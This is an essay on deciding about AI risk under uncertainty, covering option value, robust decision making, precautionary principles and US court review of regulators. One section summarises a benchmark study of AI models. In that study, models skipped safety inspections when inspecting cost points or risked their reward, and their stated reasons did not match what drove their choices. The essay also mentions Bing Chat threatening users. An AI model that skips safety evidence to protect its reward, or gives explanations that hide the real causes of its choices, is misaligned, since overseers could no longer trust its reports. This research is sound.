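If a government floods a valley for a dam, it cannot restore the valley after learning that it was valuable. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that this generally justifies some restriction of the damaging activity, even if nobody dislikes risk. Claude Henry published a similar result that year. The extra value of waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the future is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

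Suppose, in the invented example, that half of each gain or loss comes in the first six months and half in the next six, and that the developer learns after the first six whether the capability is present. If the developer has published the weights without safeguards, this knowledge does not help, and the totals are still +100 or −1000. If it began with a safeguarded model on its own servers, it has gained 40 or lost 50 so far. It can then remove the safeguards from a harmless model and gain another 50, or withdraw a dangerous one and lose another 10. Its totals are +90 or −60, instead of the +80 or −100 it would get if it could not change course.

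Now let p be 1.5%. A developer that ignored what it would learn later would value plain release at 83.5 units and safeguards at 77.3, and would publish the weights. Including the chance to change course raises the value of safeguards to 87.75, so the developer should start with them. It also lowers the probability at which plain release stops being best from about 2.2% to about 1.1%.

In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) distinguishes this kind of option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. At 1.5%, the chance to learn makes starting with safeguards about 10 units better, but it makes the developer only about 4 units better off, because the developer could already have got 83.5 from plain release.

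These reasons for waiting do not justify a developer waiting for ever. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, studied firms that cannot undo an investment and concluded that they should invest once deferring the project costs more than they expect the new information to be worth. The effects of delay can also be irreversible, since a medical model cannot help patients who died before its release. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognise, but fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

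### Looking for the conditions under which a plan fails

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, a method that leaves probabilities until last. Analysts start with a plan and test it in a computer model under many different assumptions. They identify the combinations of assumptions that make the plan fail, revise the plan to deal with them, and test it again. At the end, they show the decision-maker which weaknesses remain and what she would have to give up to remove them. She can wait until this point to ask whether the remaining combinations are likely enough to worry about.

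The developer could apply this to safeguarded release. The plan counts as failing if it does worse on average than holding back. The safeguards might be weaker than the developer thinks, so let L be the harm that a dangerous model does despite them. The plan then fails if p × (80 + L) exceeds 100. At a 10% probability of danger, it fails only if L is above 920, which would mean the safeguards hardly work. At 30%, it fails if L is above about 253. The plan is therefore at risk mainly if the danger is fairly probable and the safeguards let through more than a quarter of the harm. The developer may never be able to narrow the experts' range, but it can test its safeguards by attacking them, and it can promise to withdraw the model if users start to get around them.

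The method still depends on which assumptions the analysts choose to vary, how far they vary them and what they count as failure. They also need a model of how the harm comes about. Water planners have decades of records on rainfall and reservoirs, but nobody has comparable data on how criminals would use a new AI system.

Ziosi and colleagues report that organisations widely use robust decision making for climate and disaster risk. They also looked at cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods that weigh several criteria at once, and found that the suitability of all these techniques for frontier AI remains "largely untested". Some developers' frameworks briefly mention weighing benefits against risks. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it handles harms that nobody can quantify badly. They list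 the choice of a better approach as an open problem. A developer can use one of these methods to explain its reasoning, but cannot yet point to a record of good AI decisions made with it.

### Higher stakes, more confidence

Brian Hill, a decision theorist, proposes letting the range of probabilities depend on what is at stake. In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) imagines a regional governor who has to decide on a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. The meteorologists disagree somewhat, but the governor thinks it fair to put the probability that the fumes reach the fields at no more than 1 in 100,000, and he approves the factory. That project falls through, and the next proposal for the site is to grow genetically modified maize, whose pollen might spread to ordinary maize on the same winds. The probability is the same, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand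 times larger.

Expected utility gives the same answer for both projects, because multiplying every value by a thousand does not change which option is best. Yet the governor hesitates over the second project, and Hill thinks this is reasonable. The governor is sure enough of the estimate to risk a poor harvest, but not to risk permanently contaminating the region's maize.

Hill represents confidence with nested ranges of probabilities. A narrow range contains the probabilities that seem most plausible, and wider ranges contain more of them, so people can be more confident that the truth lies inside. A function he calls the cautiousness coefficient assigns a range to each level of stakes. In the version he studies most closely, an option's stakes are its worst possible result, and the decision-maker applies maxmin expected utility within the range assigned to those stakes.

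Suppose the experts in the release decision think p is probably below 2%, are more confident that it is below 10%, and are very confident that it is below 30%. Plain release could lose 1000 units, so the developer uses the widest range and values plain release at −230. Safeguarded release could lose 100, so the developer might use the middle range, which gives a value of 62. The developer chooses safeguards, as it would under ordinary maxmin expected utility.

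The two rules differ over a small pilot without safeguards, worth +1 if the model is harmless and −10 if it is dangerous. With so little at stake, Hill's developer can use the 2% probability of danger. The pilot then has an expected value of 0.78, so the developer runs it. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the developer must use 30% even for the pilot, which gives −2.3. It must reject the pilot because it would reject the same gamble at full size. Hill's answer seems more sensible, provided that the pilot limits the harm. Limiting access to fifty trusted testers probably would, but putting the weights online, even for a day, would not.

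Hill also suggests using wider confidence intervals when more is at stake. This would have mattered in the trial of AI help for laboratory novices, where the 95% interval stayed below a harm limit of 10 percentage points. Recalculated at 99%, the interval extends to about +10.2 points, so a regulator who thought the stakes called for 99% confidence could not conclude that the effect was below the limit.

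This approach divides the work sensibly. Scientists can report ranges at several levels of confidence without knowing what anyone will do with them, much as Jeffrey wanted. Someone with the authority to take risks on other people's behalf then decides how much confidence the stakes require. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, argues that the approach also does well by the usual standards of rationality. But the cautiousness coefficient is easy to abuse, so a developer should set it before seeing the ranges, just as it should with a harm limit.

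### Plans that come apart

Rules that use a range of probabilities can lead a careful person to make a plan and then abandon it for no good reason. Suppose a third of the balls in Ellsberg's urn are red and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You win $100 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, you are told so and may then bet on red or black. If you judge bets by their worst-case chance of winning, you would plan to bet on black, because you would then win on either black or yellow, which has a guaranteed chance of two in three. But once you learn that the ball isn't yellow, you would switch to red, because red's worst-case chance is still one in three, while black's is zero, since the urn may contain no black balls.

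Decision theorists call people dynamically inconsistent if they make a plan and then abandon it, despite learning nothing the plan did not account for. Someone who maximises expected utility with a single probability, updated in the usual way, never does this. A dynamically inconsistent developer could announce that a certain test result will lead to release, get that result, and then refuse to release, which outsiders would find hard to tell from bad faith.

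A developer can partly bind itself to its plan in advance by writing it into its safety framework. Theorists have also looked for better ways to revise a range of probabilities. In *Updating confidence in beliefs*, Hill (2022) proposes that new information should lead people to give up only the beliefs in which they have less confidence. Naming a single probability would make these methods unnecessary, as a defender of expected utility would point out, but the people at risk have no reason to accept a probability that nobody can defend.

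### Whether AI models look before they act

An AI model that acts for a company may have to make the same choice between acting now and paying to find out more. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested this with a benchmark called SAFE. Each model had to decide whether to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity, and could first inspect evidence about a possible safety problem. A model that inspected the evidence could then halt, proceed or partly fix the problem. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned nothing.

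Tafveez built 900 scenarios by varying the field, the probability of a problem (10%, 40% or 70%), its severity, the cost of inspecting and the way the scenario presented the evidence. Four models went through each scenario five times. When the scenario offered a safety report by name, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and OpenAI's o3 in 48.3%.

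Severity affected inspection rates much more than probability did. The inspection rate for o3 rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones. When the probability of a problem went from 10% to 70%, inspection rose by 14 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 21 for Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for o3, while Opus 4.8 nearly always inspected anyway. This is odd, because the models almost always justified their choices by expected value. If every problem would cause a failure and halting would avoid it, inspecting is worth 150 points times the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. A model that actually reasoned this way would be very sensitive to probability, at least for serious problems.

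People sometimes avoid evidence because knowing about a problem creates a duty to fix it. Tafveez used a separate set of 50 scenarios to test whether the models do the same. All four models always inspected when inspection was free and created no duty. Deducting 60 points for an inspection cut the rate to 72% for Opus 4.8, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet 4.6 and 18% for o3. When inspection was free, a duty to fix any problem had little effect on its own. Adding a threat to cancel the launch lowered o3's rate from 86% to 40%. The models seem to have skipped inspections mainly because of the deduction and the prospect of losing the reward.

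Opus 4.8 inspected for evidence most often but had the lowest rate of halting afterwards, at 53.0%, compared with 74.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The models' explanations were also an unreliable guide to their choices. When a model had skipped the inspection, Tafveez changed one detail at a time. Replacing a mention of scattered background records with one of a possible report changed between 48% and 80% of the decisions, but the models often left this detail out of their explanations. Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned an increase in probability, yet changed its decision in only 30% of those cases. A company that checks such decisions by reading the model's stated reasons could easily miss what caused them.

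These results come from short, artificial scenarios with four models from two companies. The severe problems, unlike the milder ones, involved discrimination and legal liability, so severity alone may not explain the difference. Another AI model sorted the explanations, and its instructions favoured the label "expected value" whenever an explanation compared costs and benefits. Every scenario stated that the model could look for evidence and what looking would cost. Tafveez did not test whether models notice for themselves that evidence is missing, as an agent at work would often have to do.

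## Precautionary principles and the case against them

A government that restricts a product before anyone has proven harm usually appeals to a precautionary principle rather than to maximin or minimax regret. A precautionary principle is any rule that permits or requires protective action without proof of harm. Such principles have appeared in international treaties since the 1980s, and they differ so much that someone can sensibly accept one and reject another.

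### Three versions

Philosophers often compare precautionary principles by how bad the possible harm must be, how strong the evidence must be, and what response should follow. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), written by scientists, lawyers and environmental activists, is more demanding. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the EU would use the idea.

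| Version | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | Less than full scientific certainty | States may not use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread | Any harm to health or the environment | A threat, even if cause and effect remain partly unproven | Take precautions; whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof |
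| European Commission | Effects on health or the environment that exceed what the EU has chosen to tolerate | Inconclusive, but with reasonable grounds for concern | If action is necessary, take proportionate measures and review them |

The Rio and Wingspread texts both state what level of evidence is not required, but neither sets a minimum, so read literally they might allow precautions based on a rumour. The Commission requires a preliminary scientific evaluation to show reasonable grounds for concern first, according to IFT Daily News (2000). European courts have since enforced a similar requirement.

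The Commission also limits the response. The criteria listed in EMFs.info's *Extracts from the Summary of the EU Communication on the precautionary principle* include treating similar cases alike and examining the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. The European Commission (2000) hoped its guidelines would stop governments from using precaution as disguised protectionism. The same worry would arise if a country cited safety when blocking a foreign AI model but left an equally risky domestic one on sale.

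The versions also assign the burden of proof differently. SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle*, a page by the network behind the 1998 meeting, says that those responsible for an activity "must vouch for its harmlessness". According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, EU authorities that act on the principle may require a producer to prove the absence of danger, but they must decide case by case and cannot extend the requirement to all products.

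Suppose a company wants to sell an AI system that controls the chemicals a sewage works adds to water before releasing it into a river. One laboratory finds that the system occasionally picks a dose that would kill the river's fish, but a second laboratory cannot reproduce the fault. Under Principle 15, the environment ministry may not use this uncertainty as a reason to reject a cheap safeguard, such as having an engineer approve each change in dose. Under the Wingspread statement, the ministry should take precautions, and the company has to prove the system safe. Under the Commission's approach, the ministry would ask scientists whether the first laboratory's result gives reasonable grounds for concern. If it does, the ministry would compare the engineer's approval with other measures, including a ban.

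### Removing an excuse or requiring action

Under Principle 15, the ministry can no longer justify inaction by saying it is not sure the system is dangerous, but it can still decline to act because a safeguard would be too expensive or would not work. The Wingspread statement, by contrast, requires someone to take precautions once an activity raises a threat of harm.

People who want to delay a rule often cite uncertainty, and the modest kind of principle removes that excuse. It therefore has a use, although critics sometimes call it empty because hardly anyone would openly reject it. It also fits the requirement that a legitimate decision rest on stated reasons, because an official who can't cite uncertainty has to name the drawback that she thinks outweighs the danger. Its weakness is that it never settles which option to choose. A principle that requires action can settle this, but it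 has to account for the dangers of that action.

### Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts the modest principles. He argues that the strong ones are incoherent because regulation also creates risks, so a rule against creating risks forbids the precautions it requires.

A strong precautionary principle can forbid every option for an AI model that finds security flaws in software. It forbids releasing the model, because criminals might use it to break into hospitals. It also forbids withholding the model, because hospitals might be left with flaws that it would have found. A release with filters is forbidden too, because the filters might let some criminals through and block some honest engineers. Even postponing the decision is forbidden, since that amounts to withholding the model for now.

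Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. A new technology's dangers are vivid, while the benefits they forgo without it are easy to miss. Someone who says "better safe than sorry" about a new model has usually assumed that the world without it is safe. Often her argument depends entirely on that assumption, and she should have to defend it.

The objection succeeds only against a principle that any risk can trigger. If the threshold is higher, the risk of the activity may meet it when the risk of the precaution does not. Defenders of precaution have therefore tried to specify when the principle applies.

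### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed in 2006 that a precautionary principle should amount to maximin, which judges each option by its worst result, but only in special circumstances. He took these from John Rawls, who had defended maximin for choosing the basic principles of a just society. Three conditions must hold:

- The decision-maker has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
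- She cares little about what she might gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have worst outcomes that she cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that she should consider only realistic outcomes, or any far-fetched disaster would be enough.

A traveller can drink from either of two wells. One is certainly clean. The water in the other tastes slightly better, but a sign too faded to read might be a warning of poison. She has no basis for estimating the probability of poison, cares little about the better taste, and would die if the water were poisoned. She should drink from the clean well. Gardiner's conditions explain why maximin is sensible here but foolish in most of life. They also answer Sunstein's objection, because the clean well carries no comparable danger.

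Frontier AI largely meets the first condition, since nobody can reliably estimate how likely it is that criminals will successfully use a model to do harm or that people will lose control of one. The third condition holds if a model could realistically help someone kill thousands of people.

The second condition is the hardest to meet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment prepared with the guidance of more than 100 experts, reports that almost a billion people use general-purpose AI and that it already helps in healthcare, scientific research and education. Someone waiting for a treatment that AI might help discover cares a great deal about gains above the minimum. The condition would also fail in the previous section's invented release decision, where holding back guaranteed −20 units and safeguarded release could bring +80.

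A single developer's caution may not guarantee a minimum outcome, because a rival can release an equally dangerous model. A government that can bind all developers comes closer to guaranteeing one, but people may still die because it delayed a medical tool they needed.

Gardiner's conditions therefore support a general halt to frontier AI only if one thinks its benefits are minor or could be delayed without much loss. They can support narrower precautions, such as having a public chatbot refuse to explain how to make a dangerous virus more contagious. Nearly all users lose nothing from the refusal, nobody has a reliable probability of misuse, and the worst outcome is a pandemic. Biologists who need the information do lose something, but the developer can give them access separately. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which filtering the training data kept models from acquiring dangerous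 biological knowledge.

### Steel's two requirements

Another philosopher, Daniel Steel, does not tie precaution to maximin. In his 2015 book, one of his two requirements for a precautionary principle is that decision-makers facing a serious threat must not follow a rule that would prevent a response merely because knowledge is missing. An agency that must put a price on every harm before acting would break this requirement whenever nobody can work out the price.

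The response must also be proportionate, which for Steel means both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle that supports it does not also count against it. It is efficient if no other consistent precaution would achieve the same aim with fewer bad side effects.

Sunstein's objection can be turned into a test, which a precautionary rule fails if, applied consistently, it also forbids the precaution it requires. Suppose a regulator stops any activity for which someone can describe a plausible route to catastrophe, and so withholds an AI model that finds security flaws. Withholding the model could also plausibly lead to catastrophe, if attackers use a flaw that nobody found in time. Her rule therefore forbids withholding the model too, so it fails the test.

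The regulator can repair her rule by asking for more evidence. Suppose she acts only if independent testers have observed the main steps towards the catastrophe. If they have watched the model break into a copy of a hospital's network, but nobody has shown that defenders would lack other ways to find the flaws, her rule supports a restriction and does not also count against it. With different evidence, the rule might count against the restriction instead. Steel's method requires the regulator to apply the same standard of evidence to the danger of the model and the danger of the restriction, which advocates on both sides often fail to do.

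The choice between a ban and a milder measure then depends on efficiency. If giving the model only to vetted hospital engineers would protect the public as well as a ban, the decision-maker should choose that restriction instead.

Steel's requirements can conflict in practice. A regulator who must prove that no better measure exists may never act, as the Environmental Protection Agency's experience with asbestos suggests. She can avoid this by comparing only the measures that people have proposed and leaving it to objectors to suggest a better one.

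### Peterson's impossibility result

Peterson (2006), in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, argues that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes. He proves two theorems, each showing that a precise version conflicts with other conditions that a rational decision rule should meet. The core of the conflict takes four steps, here with invented figures:

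1. Plan A has a 2% chance of catastrophe and otherwise yields a cure for a common disease. Plan B has the same 2% chance and otherwise yields only a slightly better search engine. A is clearly better.
2. Now lower B's chance of catastrophe. If benefits and safety can be traded against each other at all, there should be a point at which the extra safety exactly makes up for the lost cure. Say this happens at 1%. A and B are then equally good.
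3. Peterson's precautionary rule is to prefer the option that is less likely to end in catastrophe, if the catastrophes are equally bad. B has a 1% chance and A has 2%, so B is better than A.
4. B cannot be both better than A and exactly as good as A.

The rule still fails if it is weakened to require only that the safer plan be at least as good. If B is as good as A when B's risk is 1%, then B must be worse than A when its risk is 1.5%, even though B is still the safer plan.

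Someone who keeps the rule has to reject the trade-off in step 2 and hold that no benefit, however large, can justify any increase in the chance of catastrophe. Few people live like that. Most people think a friend's wedding is worth the drive, even though driving there slightly raises their chance of dying.

In *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017), Boyer-Kassem disputes several of the premises. Peterson's argument requires knowing which plan is more likely to end in catastrophe, but people usually invoke precaution when they cannot tell. The trade-off in step 2 assumes that a cure and a chance of catastrophe can be compared precisely enough to balance, but some values may not be comparable in that way. Boyer-Kassem also doubts that Peterson's rule captures what the precautionary principle means. Peterson defended his argument, and Boyer-Kassem stood by the objections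 in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017).

Later work has weakened the first two replies. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2018) proves similar results for two other formulations and concludes that the principle is hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) extends Peterson's results to cases where probabilities are unknown or values cannot be compared.

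Boyer-Kassem's doubt about the rule itself is more persuasive. Principle 15 does not rank options by their chance of catastrophe, and its reference to cost-effective measures already allows for trade-offs. Peterson's result therefore does not refute Principle 15 or most of what the European Commission proposed. It does refute the claim that an AI developer should always choose whatever makes catastrophe least likely. Peterson accepts that the principle may still have other uses, such as supporting a reversed burden of proof.

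### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues say AI policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench rules that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

Evidence about AI safety is slow to arrive for several reasons. Tests before release can miss how a model will behave afterwards. In one experiment that the report cites, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed about the same. Developers also keep much of their information private, including what they trained a model on, and the most capable systems may be available only to their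 own staff. Competition gives developers a reason to release quickly. Outsiders can rarely repeat the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The report makes no policy recommendations. Calling the problem a dilemma can make the two mistakes look more alike than they are. A legislature may be slow to repeal a useless reporting duty, but it can do so, whereas nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Waiting also helps only if better evidence arrives in time, and the report gives reasons to doubt that it will. It covers evidence from before December 2025, and by June 2026 METR could not get a measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol that it trusted.

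### How much evidence AI policy needs

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford University, and 16 co-authors called for AI policy to follow scientific evidence. They argued that policymakers should require strong evidence of a risk before pursuing "highly committal policy". A ban on publishing model weights would be such a policy, but a duty to report accidents would not.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that setting the standard of evidence too high can stop the evidence from appearing. They think the existing evidence is already skewed, because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies disclose what suits them. For example, after Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. A clean record can also mislead, since a system can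 fail after many successes. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

Companies may also have legal reasons not to look for dangers or record them. Casper and colleagues quote advice from lawyers who warn that an engineer's email about a possible defect can later help convince a jury. Unless the law requires evidence, a developer may leave regulators none, like the firm that earns more by not testing its product.

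Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is an example of the first, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is an example of the second. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, though not always a decisive one, but they think it is a reason to hurry process regulation. They list 15 aims, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of serious incidents. By their count, the United States and the United Kingdom each had only one fully in place in February 2025, a government institute that studies AI risks.

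Casper and colleagues also question some of the motives behind calls for more evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent decades asking for further research to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 2024 essay's 17 authors had ties to for-profit companies, including Meta, that the essay did not disclose. The essay should have disclosed these ties, but they do not show that its argument is wrong.

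In July 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors published a longer proposal, this time listing many of the group's commercial ties. They moved much closer to the critics' position, citing Casper and colleagues' paper and warning that companies, including tobacco companies, had used inconclusive studies to justify inaction. They recommended that policymakers encourage testing before release, require developers to publish more about their safety practices, monitor harm after release and protect independent researchers from being sued or banned for testing models. Most of these recommendations resemble items on Casper and colleagues' list. Bommasani and Casper also both belong to the group that wrote the *International AI Safety Report*.

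The agreement on rules that generate evidence matters because such rules suit both people who expect the evidence to show danger and people who expect it to be reassuring. But process rules can be more burdensome than Casper and colleagues suggest. Registering a model takes some paperwork, but an outside assessment can be expensive for a small company. If the company must wait for the assessment before release, the rule delays the product much as a substantive rule would. The case for a process rule is strongest when the rule yields information that a regulator will use, without delaying release.

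People still disagree about how strong the evidence must be to justify restrictions that are hard to reverse. Bommasani's group wants policymakers to focus on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds beyond what people can already do with, say, a search engine. This is the right comparison for judging what a restriction would achieve, but attempts to measure marginal risk can easily be inconclusive, as the trial of laboratory novices was.

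The 2025 proposal partly avoids the disagreement by having people agree on responses in advance. Legislators who disagree about whether models will soon help novices make viruses could still agree on what to do if a trial of a certain size finds that models do help. This works only if the agreement also covers an inconclusive trial, because such a result would otherwise restart the dispute.

### The case against precaution in AI

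Ahteensuu (2007) separates objections to the precautionary principle itself from objections to using it in a particular field. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, raise a serious objection of the second kind. In a 2024 book, they argue that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) are not meaningful because no past data exist to calibrate them. They conclude that governments should not base costly restrictions on these estimates.

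In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that restrictions can make society less safe. If only a few companies may build powerful models, those companies gain power, and a single failure at one of them can do more damage. Fewer outsiders can study the models or use them for defence. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and accidents wherever they come from. They also expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

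This objection identifies a way the precaution itself could cause serious harm, so it is more than a demand for proof. By Steel's test, anyone who wants to limit frontier AI to a few licensed companies has to judge that harm by the same standard of evidence as the harm from the models. The argument about probabilities is weaker, because if nobody can estimate the chance of catastrophe, nobody can say it is low enough to ignore. And slow adoption by businesses would not protect people from a criminal who downloads a dangerous model on the day of its release.

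Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is quoted by Casper and colleagues as saying that governments should depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". He may be right that existing law covers more than people think. But he treats missing knowledge as a sufficient reason to wait, which Principle 15 rules out, and he does not say who would produce that knowledge.

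In a 2025 proposal, Bommasani, Narayanan and their co-authors recommend a measure that people on both sides could accept: strengthening defences outside the AI system against some dangers. For example, a government could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences. It would not first have to establish how much any model helps people make viruses, because the checks would also stop someone who had learned the method from a textbook.

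## How American courts review regulators who act without proof

A regulator that restricts a product before anyone has proven harm should expect the manufacturer to sue. In the United States, judges then review whether the statute lets the agency act on evidence of this strength and whether the agency has rationally explained its decision, but they do not decide whether the product is dangerous.

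A single word in the statute can determine whether an inconclusive study is enough to justify regulation. Congress may tell an agency to act against whatever "endangers" the public, or only against what is "likely" to do harm. Courts usually review the agency's reasoning under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires them to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency passes this test if it considered the relevant evidence and reached a conclusion that a reasonable person could draw from it, so judges often uphold decisions they would not have made themselves.

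### Lead in gasoline

American refiners began adding lead compounds to gasoline in 1923 to make engines more efficient, and by the mid-1970s about 90% of the country's gasoline contained them. The Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973, the agency ordered refiners to cut the average lead content to half a gram per gallon, in steps over five years. Refiners and makers of the additives sued in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national regulations. A panel of three judges struck the rule down. The full court then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

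Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in large amounts. The companies denied that lead from cars would harm anyone, and the EPA could not isolate its effect, because people also swallowed lead in their food, some children ate flakes of old paint, and lead in the blood does the same harm whatever its source. Researchers could not compare people who breathed lead with people who did not, because everyone breathed it. The exposure was low, so harm might take a lifetime to appear, and cars had been emitting that much lead for 20 years at most. Giving volunteers large doses to speed up the results would have been unethical.

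The companies argued that the EPA had to show that lead from cars was dangerous "in and of itself". Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered with an example. If airborne lead gave someone a blood level of 30 micrograms per 100 grams and her food added another 30, neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be. If the EPA had to consider each source separately, it could hardly ever restrict any of them. It had chosen cars because they were the large source it could most easily reduce.

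### Risk, harm and weak studies

The companies also argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, or at least of probable harm. Wright replied that a hurricane can endanger a town even if it misses. He accepted the EPA's reading, which required only a "significant risk of harm". The worse the harm would be, the less probable it has to be, so a small chance of a great harm can count as a danger. The error-cost formula for skating on thin ice gives the same result.

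Wright relied partly on an earlier case about a mining company that dumped asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, where several towns got their drinking water. Nobody had proven that swallowing the fibres causes cancer, but another appeals court found a "reasonable medical concern" and held that this was enough to make the company stop, because cancer is so serious. The court gave the company a reasonable time to do so because the risk was fairly remote.

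The EPA had no decisive study of lead from cars, but it had three types of evidence:

- It calculated how much lead in the air would bring an average adult up to 40 micrograms, the level it treated as a warning sign. Parts of the largest cities already had that much.
- Surveys across different cities showed no consistent pattern, probably because diets varied so much. Within single cities or neighbourhoods, people who breathed more lead had more of it in their blood.
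- Two small laboratory studies took account of what the volunteers ate. Both found that a significant part of the lead in their blood came from the air, in amounts close to those the EPA had calculated.

Wright conceded that the surveys might not have been enough on their own. But he thought that scientific evidence is cumulative, so several inconclusive results pointing the same way make a conclusion more likely to be right. The Supreme Court took a less generous view of the weak studies Robert Joiner's experts relied on, but the EPA needed only a rational basis for a rule to protect the public, not proof of what had made one person ill. Wright added that the court might well have upheld the opposite decision on the same 10,000 pages of evidence.

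### What the dissenters objected to

According to *Precautionary Controls*, a commentary on the case, the majority and the minority disagreed about almost everything, including the meaning of "will endanger", the quality of the evidence, how closely judges should examine it, and whether the EPA had followed a proper procedure. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who wrote for three of the four dissenters, thought that only harm already done by exhaust lead could convincingly prove future harm.

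Wilkey had reason to worry, because if judges must let an agency act on any hypothesis that is not irrational, it is hard to say what evidence would be too weak. Wright answered only that the agency may not act on "hunches or wild guesses". But Wilkey's own test cannot work for a harm that takes a lifetime to appear, because a whole generation would have breathed the lead before anyone could meet the test. His side had a stronger case on procedure, since the EPA published the final version of its health study on the same day as the rule, after the last public comment period had closed.

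Even the judges in the majority disagreed about how well they could review scientific evidence. Chief Judge David Bazelon thought that judges without technical training could not review it reliably and should instead make sure that the agency had exposed its reasoning to criticism. Judge Harold Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had acted rationally. That asks a lot of judges, but a judge who reviews only the procedure cannot tell whether the agency's explanation is sound or just well written.

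Lead turned out to be more harmful than the EPA had claimed. American health authorities now consider a child's blood lead level high at 3.5 micrograms per 100 millilitres, less than a tenth of the EPA's warning level. The judges could not have known this in 1976, so it does not show that they were right to uphold the rule.

### The benzene case

Four years later, the Supreme Court required more evidence from another agency. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence of harm at 10 parts per million or less. It assumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and set the limit as low as industry could feasibly go. The Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum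 Institute* (1980), usually called the benzene case.

Justice John Paul Stevens wrote the leading opinion, though no majority joined all of it. The statute required OSHA to provide safe workplaces, and he reasoned that "safe" does not mean free of all risk, since many everyday activities carry some risk. OSHA therefore had to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit. Stevens wrote that a one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a glass of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a significant risk in regularly breathing gasoline vapour if it had a one in a thousand chance of being fatal. OSHA had to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but it could use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

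This standard involves two probabilities, and it can give odd results. Suppose a chemical has a 60% chance of killing 3 of every 1,000 workers exposed to it and a 40% chance of being harmless. A significant risk is more likely than not, so OSHA may act. Suppose a second chemical has a 30% chance of killing 100 of every 1,000 workers and a 70% chance of being harmless. A significant risk is less likely than not, so OSHA may have to leave this chemical alone. Yet on average the second chemical would kill 30 of every 1,000 workers, and the first fewer than two. OSHA could try to avoid this problem by treating the average, a 3% chance of death, as the risk. If a court refused to accept that, the test would work worst for dangers that are improbable but catastrophic.

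Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four dissenters, objected that workers would bear the burden of medical uncertainty. He had a point, because scientists often cannot measure a risk until many people have been exposed to it. OSHA later estimated the risk and set the same limit, 1 part per million, in 1987. In the meantime, some workers breathed more benzene than the struck-down rule would have allowed.

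### When uncertainty counts as a reason

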